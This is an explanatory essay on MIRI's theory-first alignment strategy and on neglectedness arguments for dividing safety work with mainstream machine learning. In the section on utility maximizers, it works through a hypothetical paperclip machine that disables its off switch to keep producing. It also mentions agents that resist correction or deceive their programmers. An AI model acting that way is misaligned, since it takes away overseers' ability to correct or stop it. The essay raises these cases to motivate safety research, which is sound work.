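# Neglectedness and Comparative Advantage as Reasons for Theory-First AI Safety Research

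## The early AI safety field and the argument for dividing the work

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. In the early 2010s only a handful of people worked on it full-time, and most of them chose mathematical or conceptual problems. Few ran experiments with machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. One reason they gave was that a tiny field should work on the problems other researchers would ignore and leave the rest to those researchers.

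Alignment is hard because people rarely write down everything they mean. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer. It steals resources, fills the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnaps test subjects. Its designers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but the second half of that goal depends on shared human background that no one had put into the machine. Soares and Fallenstein reserved the word "aligned" for smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. The term now also covers ordinary systems and usually means doing what people intend, whether or not the goal is good. Writings from before 2014 mostly use the term "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that keeps humane values as it rewrites and improves itself.

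### MIRI and the size of the field

Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. According to MIRI's later history of its own strategy, Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the organization turned to alignment around 2003. For most of the following decade it did more outreach than research, running an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and building an online community around Yudkowsky's essays on rationality.

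That changed in early 2013, when the organization, until then the Singularity Institute, took its present name, gave up the Summit and its rationality training, and made mathematical research its priority. MIRI (2013) gave its reasons in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and a new center at Cambridge had begun to do public outreach with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Good strategic research, on how AI might develop and which interventions would help, was hard to buy because so few people could do it. MIRI also claimed a "comparative advantage" in Friendly AI research, pointing to Yudkowsky's earlier work and its own role as a host of workshops. A precisely stated mathematical problem could also win academic attention quickly. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

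MIRI's *2013 in Review* provides the firmest dated headcount. At the end of 2013, the institute had five full-time staff. Yudkowsky was the only full-time researcher, and the other four handled management and operations. Thirty-five researchers attended at least one of the year's five workshops. Most were graduate students, postdocs or independent researchers, and three held faculty posts at the assistant professor level or above.

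The only worldwide figure is an informed guess by Nick Bostrom, who directed FHI. In an interview posted by the Oxford Martin School, given around the publication of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he said that "probably about six people" were working on how to control a machine much smarter than its makers, though he added that the number was hard to estimate. If there were six, one researcher changing topics would shift a sixth of the field's effort, so it is understandable that people argued so much about which topics to choose.

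*Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a 2017 guest post on the site of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the field in 2014 as split about evenly between FHI and MIRI. FHI worked on large questions about humanity's long-term prospects and did limited technical research. MIRI followed a technical agenda that put little emphasis on deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Even at the end of 2016, the largest group was MIRI, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. Google DeepMind, a company laboratory, probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers.

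### Theory, experiment and the utility maximizer

Theory-first researchers look for definitions, theorems and conceptual clarity before anyone experiments on working systems. In its 2015 post *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI gave the example of asking what program, run on a computer the size of Jupiter, would make the universe contain as much diamond as possible.

Nobody could write that program, and more computing power would not have helped. Researchers did know, in principle, how to write a program that maximizes a score it receives from outside. Such a program can run through every simple hypothesis about what produces the score, discard those that contradict its observations, and choose the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will score highest. It can do this without interpreting the contents of any hypothesis. A program meant to maximize diamond receives no such score, so it has to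 find the carbon atoms within its own model of the world, and it must still find them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

"Agent foundations" is MIRI's name for its research program on idealized reasoning and decision-making, the core of which is also called "highly reliable agent design". MIRI did not expect anyone to run the resulting algorithms, and used computer chess as an analogy. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the whole tree of possible moves, which is far too large for any real machine to search. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion more than four decades later, relied on shortcuts and approximations, but its builders could think in terms of trees and search.

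Empirical robustness researchers start with a trained model, measure how it behaves on unusual or hostile inputs, and try to improve its behavior. For example, a researcher might train an image classifier on clear photographs, count its errors on foggy ones, and change the training until it makes fewer. The resulting measurements hold for inputs like those tested.

Soares and Fallenstein thought this was not enough for a system that could invent plans its makers had never imagined. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search that mutates and selects candidate designs) to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would have missed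 this trick. However, a test on real hardware revealed it, so the example also supports empirical testing.

Much of the early theory concerned a particular kind of imaginary agent, the utility maximizer. Such an agent has a fixed utility function *U*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each action *a* it computes the expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o* and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action. It then takes the action with the highest total. Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes. Suppose it expects to make a million if it runs undisturbed and a thousand if its owners switch it off, and suppose it thinks the two equally likely. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500,500 paperclips, and disabling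 the switch is worth 1,000,000. So the machine disables the switch. No malice enters the calculation.

The same arithmetic shows why the "shutdown problem" in the 2014 agenda is harder than it looks. The task is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. The obvious fix, a bonus for shutting down, leaves the paperclip machine indifferent to the button only if the bonus is exactly 999,000. With a smaller bonus the machine still guards the button, and with a larger one it prefers to be off and presses the button itself. The required figure also changes whenever the machine's expectations do. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had proposed utility indifference, a technique for keeping the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent, and Soares and Fallenstein considered it a partial solution.

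In the utility-maximizer frame, researchers pose alignment problems as problems about agents with a fixed utility function. This helps them state questions about off switches and incentives precisely, but it is much less helpful for a trained network in which nobody can identify a utility function.

### The division-of-labor argument

Mainstream machine learning here means the university and company researchers who choose their problems without concern for catastrophic risk from AI. The argument is about what a small safety field should do, given that these researchers vastly outnumber its own.

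1. The field is tiny and cannot work on everything. The headcounts above bear this out for 2013 and 2014. For why smallness should affect the choice of problem, see *How neglectedness raises the value of extra work*.
2. Mainstream researchers will do some safety-relevant work for reasons of their own. A company that sells a driving system wants it to work in fog, whatever the company thinks about superintelligence. For the record on this, see *Whether mainstream machine learning did the robustness work*.
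3. Mainstream researchers will not do certain theoretical work. For the dispute over what academics would take up, see *Comparative advantage between a small group and academia*.
4. That theoretical work matters, and people have to do it before very capable systems arrive. For its results, see *What the theoretical work produced*. For the rival plan of delegation, which leaves research tasks to AI systems instead of doing them by hand beforehand, see *Which alignment research can be left to AI systems*.
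5. So the tiny field should do the theoretical work and leave the rest to the mainstream. For the two halves of this inference, see the sections on neglectedness and on comparative advantage.

Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives relative to its importance. If the first researchers on a problem make the easiest discoveries, an extra person achieves more on a problem that few people have worked on. Replaceability is how likely it is that someone else would do the same work anyway. If a safety researcher publishes a robustness result that a company would have published a year later, the world gets the result one year sooner. Comparative advantage is the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than another party, which means giving up less valuable work to do it. Even if a professor is better than a MIRI researcher at both experiments and logic, it can make sense for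 the MIRI researcher to do the logic if the professor's time on experiments is valuable enough.

MIRI's staff argued along these lines. The 2014 agenda leaves out program verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification), mainly because an active community was already studying it, and focuses on problems that normal AI research might not solve. Two years later, MIRI (2016) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The first contribution that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher, listed was research on aligned AI that academia and industry would not produce by default. Soares said he would consider MIRI less important if he saw evidence that there were no such gaps, or that academia and industry would fill them by default. Showing either would be a fair way to refute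 premise 3.

An earlier source presents the argument alongside others. On October 27, 2013, MIRI's Yudkowsky and its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, met to discuss the institute's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript.

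In it Muehlhauser explains his own turn from strategy to technical research partly by the need to make technical progress "since no one else will", but he says his reasons were "largely" different. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build the systems, and he thought technical problems would attract stronger thinkers and more interest from academia. So for at least one of the two people who set MIRI's course, the division of labor was one consideration among several. *Whether prioritization or the utility-maximizer frame decided the early choices* discusses how much it mattered.

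Academic interest is also in tension with premise 3. If mathematicians readily take up such problems once someone has stated them well, the small field's special contribution is to state the problems, and it need not solve them all itself. MIRI's first year of trying to interest researchers gave the premise modest support, because the workshops introduced many new researchers to the program but less independent work followed than MIRI had hoped.

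### Timeline, 2013–2023

- **October 2013.** Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser debate MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, in the year of the institute's turn to mathematics.
- **2014.** Soares and Fallenstein write the agent foundations agenda, which MIRI publishes as a technical report.
- **2016.** MIRI adds a machine-learning agenda under Jessica Taylor and splits its research time between the two programs. The new agenda starts from what MIRI staff called a relatively pessimistic scenario, with little time left and AI systems no more principled than the deep learning of the day. One forum user asked why an institute devoted to neglected research was moving into machine learning at all. Taylor replied that her topics were still quite neglected, though others might have researched some of them anyway, perhaps significantly later.
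- **November 2018.** Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, describes a change of direction toward attacking the old conceptual confusions with software and experiments. By MIRI's later account, this engineering-heavy work was its main focus from 2017 to 2020.
- **2023.** MIRI turns to policy and communications, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Technical research continues at a lower priority, because MIRI no longer expects the alignment field to make progress quickly enough.

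## How MIRI's 2014 agenda selected its problems

The 2014 agenda exists in two versions. MIRI posted the first version, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), on December 23, 2014, with a short announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein later revised it under the title *Agent Foundations*, and it became a book chapter in 2017.

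Both versions present the same six research topics and defend them by the same four criteria: a problem should be tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment, and unsafe to hand to earlier AI systems. The December version gives the criteria near the end, as reasons for a choice readers have already seen, while the revision gives them in the introduction, where they look like rules set before the choice. The order of presentation doesn't show whether the criteria or the choice came first (see *Whether prioritization or the utility-maximizer frame decided the early choices*).

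### The four criteria

A problem is tractable if it is concrete and researchers can make progress on it immediately. Most alignment work wasn't tractable in 2014, because nobody had a design for a smarter-than-human machine. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand exactly what problem such a system should solve and why a particular practical system would solve it. They could work on defining the problem right away, but explaining why a particular system solved it had to wait until that system existed. They expected the definition to help whether such machines were ten years away or a hundred.

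Theorists working this far ahead can still discover that they are wrong. Soares (2015), then MIRI's new executive director, gave an example in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Armstrong had formally defined a utility-indifferent agent, and Fallenstein found a way in which that agent succumbs to blackmail.

A problem counts as uncrowded if research on it is not already abundant (neglectedness) and normal AI research is liable to leave it unsolved (replaceability). Program verification fails the first condition. Soares and Fallenstein call it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but they leave it to others because a "vibrant community" is already working on it. This is the clearest division-of-labor reasoning in either version.

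MIRI's researchers left only part of the work on verification to others. They write that existing techniques could ensure that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general that must run an entire war would be a different problem, because the general can invent strategies that nobody foresaw. One of the agenda's six topics starts from this harder case and studies it with formal logic.

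A focused problem is one whose solution would help people design aligned systems specifically, not just intelligent systems in general. The agenda favors such problems out of concern that if researchers learn to build general intelligence first, powerful systems will exist before anyone has the tools to use them safely. Neither version of the agenda names a topic that failed this test, and two of the chosen topics, decision theory and logical uncertainty, pass it only narrowly. Some readers thought these two sounded like generic AI theory. Soares and Fallenstein accept that progress on them might make intelligent systems easier to build, but claim it would make aligned ones "drastically easier" to design, which the revision changed to "markedly easier".

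In the 2015 question session Soares went further and said that a good theory of logical uncertainty was quite likely to shorten the time until advanced AI. He accepted this, preferring ten years that end in systems with solid foundations to twenty in which developers spend nineteen accumulating hacks and the last adding patches. That trade is defensible, but research that might bring powerful AI years closer is an odd example of focusing on alignment.

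The remaining criterion was that people could not safely delegate the problem to AI systems, which Soares and Fallenstein expected to take over much of computer science. Their main example was error-tolerant design, which means building agents that do not resist correction. An agent with incentives to deceive its programmers is a bad choice for this job. They considered computer vision safer to delegate because most agents pursue their goals better if they see better. A capable automated engineer could therefore make solid contributions to vision even if its own vision was poor at first.

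MIRI's researchers also thought it risky to delegate a task before understanding it. For example, someone who knows Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, can ask a machine for better approximations to it. Without probability theory, they could only ask for good ways to revise their confidence, which is too vague to delegate.

The December version also answers an objection that the revision omits, which is that people could build a system that makes good enough decisions, confine it to areas where they trust it, and let it develop a better decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein reply that existing knowledge was not sufficient even for this indirect approach. Their reply is about what people knew in 2014, so it could stop being true. *Which alignment research can be left to AI systems* covers what has happened since.

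### The six topics

| Topic | Central question | Earlier work in the agenda's references |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains the agent itself? | Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction (1964) and Marcus Hutter's extension of it (2000) |
| Decision theory | What would happen if an agent took an action that it will not in fact take? | Philosophers and mathematicians since Pascal |
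| Logical uncertainty | What probability should a reasoner give to a fact that it could deduce with enough time, but has not? | Logicians since at least 1955 |
| Vingean reflection (after the writer Vernor Vinge) | How can an agent have good reason to trust a smarter successor whose actions it cannot predict? | Mostly MIRI's own papers, building on Gödel's theorems |
| Error tolerance | How can designers build an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off? | Stephen Omohundro on the default drives of AI systems (2008) |
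| Value specification | How can a system learn what its operators want? | Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell on inferring goals from behavior (2000) |

The first four topics belong to highly reliable agent design. Soares and Fallenstein attribute this emphasis to tractability, since reliable design had yielded the most questions that researchers could start on. They also label the question of how to act under moral uncertainty, which falls under value specification, as philosophical because most of the work on it was not yet technical.

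The uncrowded criterion is harder to apply. Decision theory had a large literature, so applying the test to whole fields would have ruled it out along with program verification. Soares explained in 2015 that people had worked on logical uncertainty for decades and on decision theory for centuries "without solving the AI-alignment-relevant parts". A prisoner's dilemma between exact copies of a program illustrates one unsolved part. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two identical deterministic programs are certain to make the same choice. Standard causal reasoning holds the other program's move fixed while varying one's own, so it recommends defection, and both programs do worse than if they had cooperated. A theory that accounts for the logical link between the copies has to specify what counts as a copy,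 and MIRI found no satisfactory account of this in the existing literature.

So the criterion applies to questions within a field, and using it requires judging which questions other people will neglect. Outsiders could dispute that judgment. One reader of *MIRI's Approach* commented that anyone building general AI would need models of the world at several levels of detail. The reader thought experimental machine learning was the best way to get them, so AI researchers with no interest in risk would solve the problem anyway. If that was right, part of the work on realistic world-models didn't meet MIRI's own criterion.

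### Applying the criteria to trained classifiers

Soares and Fallenstein never apply their criteria to the robustness of trained classifiers, so what follows is a reconstruction. Fixing an image classifier that makes errors in fog is tractable, because researchers can start experimenting at once. The problem probably fails the uncrowded criterion, because companies that sell vision systems already have reasons to fix it. It also fails the focus criterion, because a classifier that works in fog is a better product whether or not anyone cares about alignment. The agenda also gives computer vision as an example of work that people can leave to machines, so by these standards Soares and Fallenstein would have left the problem to others.

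The result is different if the classifier judges outcomes instead of photographs. Soares and Fallenstein imagine training data that label many happy humans "good" and many suffering humans "bad". The simplest rule that fits the data might favor anything human-shaped that mimics happiness, and an agent following it might build large numbers of smiling animatronic figures. More accurate perception would not correct this, and the agent would have no motive to change a rule that defines its goals.

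One of the agenda's open problems, ambiguity identification, is how a system can find the dimensions on which its training data give no information and ask its operators about them. Soares and Fallenstein note that the problem is not unique to value learning. A classifier trained only on clear photographs has the same gap in its data. The agenda therefore included a problem closely related to robustness research, although it posed the problem as a formal question and proposed no experiments. MIRI's later machine-learning agenda, by Taylor et al. (2016), grew out of the topics of value specification and error tolerance.

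### What MIRI wrote about machine learning in 2015

The slogan "leave empirical robustness to academia" fits the reasoning in these documents better than it fits their wording. The only subject Soares and Fallenstein explicitly leave to others is program verification, which is mathematical rather than empirical.

*MIRI's Approach*, from the summer of 2015, discusses machine learning more. MIRI observed that researchers were making deep networks more capable without a solid understanding of how they worked internally. It added that many people were building tools to make the networks more transparent, and that many more were working on the theory of deep learning. This comes close to saying that mainstream researchers were already handling the problem, but it concerns only transparency and theory, and the post doesn't discuss the robustness of classifiers. MIRI also didn't dismiss experiments,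 since it called extensive testing essential, though not sufficient.

MIRI also selects problems differently in the post. It first asks which problems nobody could solve even in a much easier version of the task, then applies three filters. It keeps "uncrowded" from the agenda, drops "focused", and now uses "critical" for problems that people cannot safely delegate. It also narrows "tractable" to problems on which researchers can do productive mathematical research today, and that wording alone could exclude an experimental program.

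Computer vision would be ruled out even before the three filters were applied. MIRI argues that, given a tamper-proof box that shows pictures and scores answers, vision is a score-maximizing problem that programmers already know how to solve in principle. Deep learning makes such problems solvable in practice. MIRI considers them important for building capable systems but a lower priority for aligning them. A robustness problem in vision would presumably also be ruled out because of the kind of problem it is, regardless of how many people were already working on it. MIRI calls the three filters usually uncontroversial and the opening question controversial.

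Soares's question session contains even less on the subject. He mentions machine learning transparency once, as something that might or might not count as Friendly AI research, and does not mention robustness. He does divide the work between MIRI and academia, but by stage of research. He thought academics were much better at exploring problems that someone had already formalized than at formalizing vague ones, which left the formalizing to MIRI.

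A participant also asked Soares which part of reducing existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) was most neglected, and he named policy work and international coordination. MIRI did neither at the time. It specialized almost entirely in technical research and chose its researchers for their skill in mathematics and computer science, so neglectedness cannot have been its only criterion.

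### The separate case for theory

Soares and Fallenstein have another argument for theory that does not depend on what anyone else is doing. It rests on the chess analogy. In an 1836 essay on a supposed chess-playing automaton, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. The automaton was indeed a hoax, but Poe was wrong about machines because he lacked Shannon's idea of searching a tree of moves. Soares and Fallenstein argue that without this idea it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut for playing chess, because nobody could say what the shortcut was supposed to approximate. They wanted to supply the equivalent idea for general intelligence.

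MIRI concedes that application has often come before theory, but argues that theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. The December version calls it crucial that "the theory come first". The revision narrows this to "certain theoretical insights", which leaves room for much of the theory to develop alongside working systems.

This case does not depend on the topics being neglected. If Soares and Fallenstein were right, developers would have needed the results before building a superintelligent system even if a thousand academics had been studying logical uncertainty in 2014. Only the advice to MIRI would have changed, because its three researchers (as of mid-2015) might have done more good elsewhere. And if the theory was unnecessary, neglect was not a reason to work on it.

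The chess analogy is limited because chess has exact rules and a precise definition of winning, while part of the difficulty in alignment is that nobody can write down the goal. In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell argued that modern machine learning resembles computer graphics, where people find approximations by intuition and judge them by experiment. He proposed testing safety on populations of childlike AI systems before any became superintelligent. Soares, who wrote the post, replied that builders of expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules, could have defended their special cases in the same way before Judea Pearl and others formalized probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a class of improvised methods. Cannell answered that those models had taken over only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were replacing expert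 systems nearly everywhere else. His reply is a good one about how AI becomes capable, but it does not show that experiments are enough to make a superintelligent system safe.

MIRI also appealed to history, citing Turing and Church on computation and Kolmogorov on probability as people who laid foundations well before others needed them. The probability example is less encouraging than it looks because, by MIRI's own account, mathematicians and philosophers ran into paradoxes for hundreds of years before Kolmogorov succeeded.

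The December version has a section on whether the work might turn out to be irrelevant. Soares and Fallenstein answer that any work done in advance carries this risk, and that the choice is between starting now and trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. They suggest that reluctance to start reflects a biased fear of wasted effort. In the revision, the section is cut to one sentence: the work may prove irrelevant, but making no preparations is substantially riskier. Both answers compare theory with doing nothing, so they don't help a researcher choose between theory and experiments.

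In the question session, Soares described four ways the work could fail to matter. Researchers might reach advanced AI by copying the brain, or MIRI might not finish the theory in time. Someone else might get to the theory first, which he would count as a win. Or it might be possible to build a safe general AI without understanding, even in theory, why it works, though he did not think this likely enough "to bet the universe on it".

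## How neglectedness raises the value of extra work

The division-of-labor argument assumes that the number of people already working on a problem should affect who takes it up next. The usual reason is that returns diminish, so the eleventh person on a problem tends to add more than the thousand-and-first. MIRI uses this idea informally in its "uncrowded" criterion, and effective altruists have turned it into a formula.

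### The three factors

In a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo (2022) traces the formula to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 for GiveWell Labs. Karnofsky also took part in the strategy debate with MIRI in October 2013. GiveWell Labs later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Strategic cause selection*, an early list of criteria, already favored causes that had few other strong funders and that markets and politics were unlikely to address.

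A career-advice charity then developed a quantitative version with FHI staff. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good done by one more person into three factors:

- Importance, or scale, is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability, or solvability, is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
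- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra person or dollar.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the intermediate units and leaves the good done per extra person. One more person adds 10% to the workforce on a problem if ten people already work on it, but only 0.1% if 1,000 do. Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate. 80,000 Hours originally scored it qualitatively, and *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains the switch to asking what share of the problem a doubling of resources would solve.

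The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that the intermediate quantities cancel, so the formula contains no information about the world. The algebra is correct, but splitting the formula into factors is still useful if tractability stays about the same as a field grows, and only then, because someone can estimate tractability once and afterwards only need to count the people working in the field. Tractability does stay constant when returns are logarithmic.

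### Logarithmic returns

Suppose the total value of the work on a problem is

V(R) = k ln R,

where R is the resources already spent, ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant for that problem. The value of one more unit is the slope of this curve:

dV/dR = k/R.

Of the three factors, k combines importance and tractability, and 1/R is neglectedness. Doubling the resources adds k ln 2, or about 0.69k, whether the field goes from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

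Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, gave an argument for this curve that starts from ignorance. He imagines a problem with a fixed difficulty, such that a certain amount of work solves it and anything less achieves nothing. Nobody knows the difficulty even to within a factor of ten. If every order of magnitude between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y* is equally likely, the chance that *z* units of work are enough is

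P(success by *z*) = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

For example, let the limits be 1 and 10,000 person-years. Going from 10 person-years to 20 adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000, which takes a hundred times as much work.

These are chances estimated before anyone starts. People who have worked for a long time without success also learn that the problem was not one of the easy ones. Cotton-Barratt gives the updated chance for the next unit of work as 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*z*)). With the same limits, the next person-year is then worth about 33 times as much after 10 unsuccessful person-years as after 1,000, instead of 100 times. Fallenstein, who co-wrote MIRI's agenda, and Mennen had earlier proposed a related model of how hard it is to build general AI, in which the chance of success also falls in proportion to the work already done.

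For a research field with many problems, Cotton-Barratt assumes that difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. There are then about as many problems of difficulty 10 to 20 as of difficulty 100 to 200, but the harder group takes ten times as much work. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total effort therefore brings roughly the same benefit. He got a similar curve of benefit against effort whether researchers chose problems perfectly or worked on all of them at once. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), which appeared less than three weeks before MIRI posted its agenda, turned the approach into a formula for the benefit of research per dollar.

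According to Cotton-Barratt, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that the number of first-rate discoveries grows steadily while the resources going into science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though perhaps not only because the easiest drugs were found first.

The evidence is weaker for new fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grows logarithmically with the total number of contributors in mature fields, but as the square root of the total in young ones. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor proxy for progress. But agent foundations was a very young field in 2014, and the advantage of working on a neglected problem is smaller under a square-root curve than under a logarithmic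 one.

### An illustrative comparison

Suppose 10 people work on alignment theory and 1,000 on the robustness of trained models. The theory has a 10% chance of mattering for the safety of advanced AI, and the robustness work has a 50% chance. Both problems have the same k and stakes. These numbers are invented.

The next theorist is worth 0.10 × k/10 = 0.01k, and the next experimenter is worth 0.50 × k/1,000 = 0.0005k. The theorist is worth 20 times as much, even though the theory is five times less likely to matter, because a hundred times fewer people work on it.

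With square-root returns, the same figures give the theorist an advantage of only 2 to 1. The advantage also depends on assuming equal k. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that logarithmic returns limit how much problems differ in tractability, but a 100-fold difference could still more than cancel a factor of 20. Differences between people can be just as large. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. R should also include all the work ever done on a problem, and current headcount is only a rough substitute.

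Suppose next that only 50 of the 1,000 robustness researchers do work that bears on the safety of advanced AI. A newcomer who picks a relevant robustness question joins those 50, so the newcomer's work is worth 0.50 × k/50 = 0.01k, the same as the theorist's. With fewer than 50 relevant researchers, robustness is the better choice. The comparison depends on how much mainstream research counts as safety work, and estimates of that by people in the field differ by large factors.

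### What counts as safety work

Most early estimates counted only people who said they were working on AI safety. In 2017, for example, 80,000 Hours put the number at fewer than 100 worldwide. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020) argued that such figures leave out a great deal of relevant academic work.

He began with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. To find the relevant share, he added up two kinds of work: research on making AI more capable that also makes current systems safer, and research aimed directly at the safety of current systems. He then multiplied each by the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with advanced AI.

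In an invented example, 90% of AI research is on capabilities, 10% of that overlaps with short-term safety, 1% of AI research is directly on short-term safety, and 5% of short-term safety work carries over to advanced AI. The relevant share is 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5%, or 450 out of 90,000 researchers. Leech also assumed that this adjacent work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed explicitly at advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of 90 dedicated people. If 1% carried over instead of 5%, the equivalent would be 18.

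For comparison, Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, since late 2018, and he knew that 37 of them were full-time. He concluded that academia's contribution was at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's. He meant this as a lower bound, since he left out industry, nontechnical academics and the best-known academic safety centers. He also ignored universities' advantages in senior supervisors and access to government money. He said he was highly confident that the contribution was notable but had low confidence in the particular estimates.

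As a check, Leech listed academic work with implications for alignment. Some of it was experimental or nearly so, such as adversarial training, in which a model trains on inputs designed to fool it. The list also included AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent from 2000, and Gödel machines, a 2003 model of a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Both are close to agent foundations, so academics had not entirely neglected that area.

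Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, replied that there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought the discount should more likely be larger, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people who are trying to do something else rarely help with its core problems. He estimated that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If an 80% discount makes the two contributions equal, a 70–30 split implies a discount of about 91%. Shlegeris also pointed out that Leech had found nine notable academic results over two decades, but had named two results from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that he considered more significant.

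Vojta Kovařík, who had commented on Leech's draft, was less certain. He thought that not knowing about the risks of advanced AI might make a researcher's work 10% less useful, but he would not have been too surprised if the figure were 98%. Applying these discounts to the 1,000 robustness researchers in the invented example gives the following results.

| Discount on mainstream work | Equivalent number of safety researchers | Value of the next theorist relative to the next safety-minded experimenter |
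|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 |
| 80% (Leech) | 200 | 4 |
| 91% (implied by Shlegeris's estimate) | 90 | 1.8 |
| 95% (break-even) | 50 | 1 |
| 98% (Kovařík's high figure) | 20 | 0.4 |

The table shows a tension in the division-of-labor argument. If mainstream research produces little of value, the relevant part of robustness is neglected too, so people who expect this have less reason to leave robustness to mainstream researchers. The argument works best if those researchers are good at the safety problems they take up and uninterested in the others.

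Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours commented that most problems receive indirect contributions, so counting them lowers the priority of AI safety only relative to causes that receive proportionally less. He thought counting them probably did make AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but maybe not relative to global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most. Within AI safety, robustness gets more outside help than theory, because companies and academics have their own reasons to work on robustness but few such reasons to work on agent foundations.

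The dedicated field has grown a great deal. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical AI safety work in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and that another 500 were working on policy, governance and other nontechnical topics. He lists three active technical organizations in agent foundations, with eight people in total, and treats MIRI's group of about ten as closed in 2024.

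McAleese's count, like the estimates Leech criticized, covers people at organizations that focus on safety. One commenter who works on technical safety in academia thought it substantially underestimated the field, because many academics do such work without using the label. McAleese agreed that he was using the staff of safety organizations as a proxy. His count also clearly shows that theory became a small part of technical safety research. With eight theorists and about 600 other researchers, the next theorist would be worth roughly 15 times as much as the next person elsewhere if the 10% and 50% chances from the example still held. That figure would be misleading if people left theory because they learned it was unlikely to work.

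### Dewey's assessment for Open Philanthropy

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his view of highly reliable agent design, a neglected research program that he doubted. He had to decide whether to recommend more money for it. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for the program.

Dewey thought that if the research became highly mature and people did little other alignment research, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems. He mainly doubted that the theory would apply. He had found no case in which someone used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system, derived from desirable principles, to fix or prevent a problem in a real system. Much of his remaining hope came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the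 machine learning of 2017.

Dewey's estimate fell to about 10% once he took other alignment research into account, and he considered this the figure that mattered for decisions. He thought the most promising alternative was to train systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that humans would endorse. He thought this approach fit the AI research of the time and that, if it succeeded, agent foundations would have little to add.

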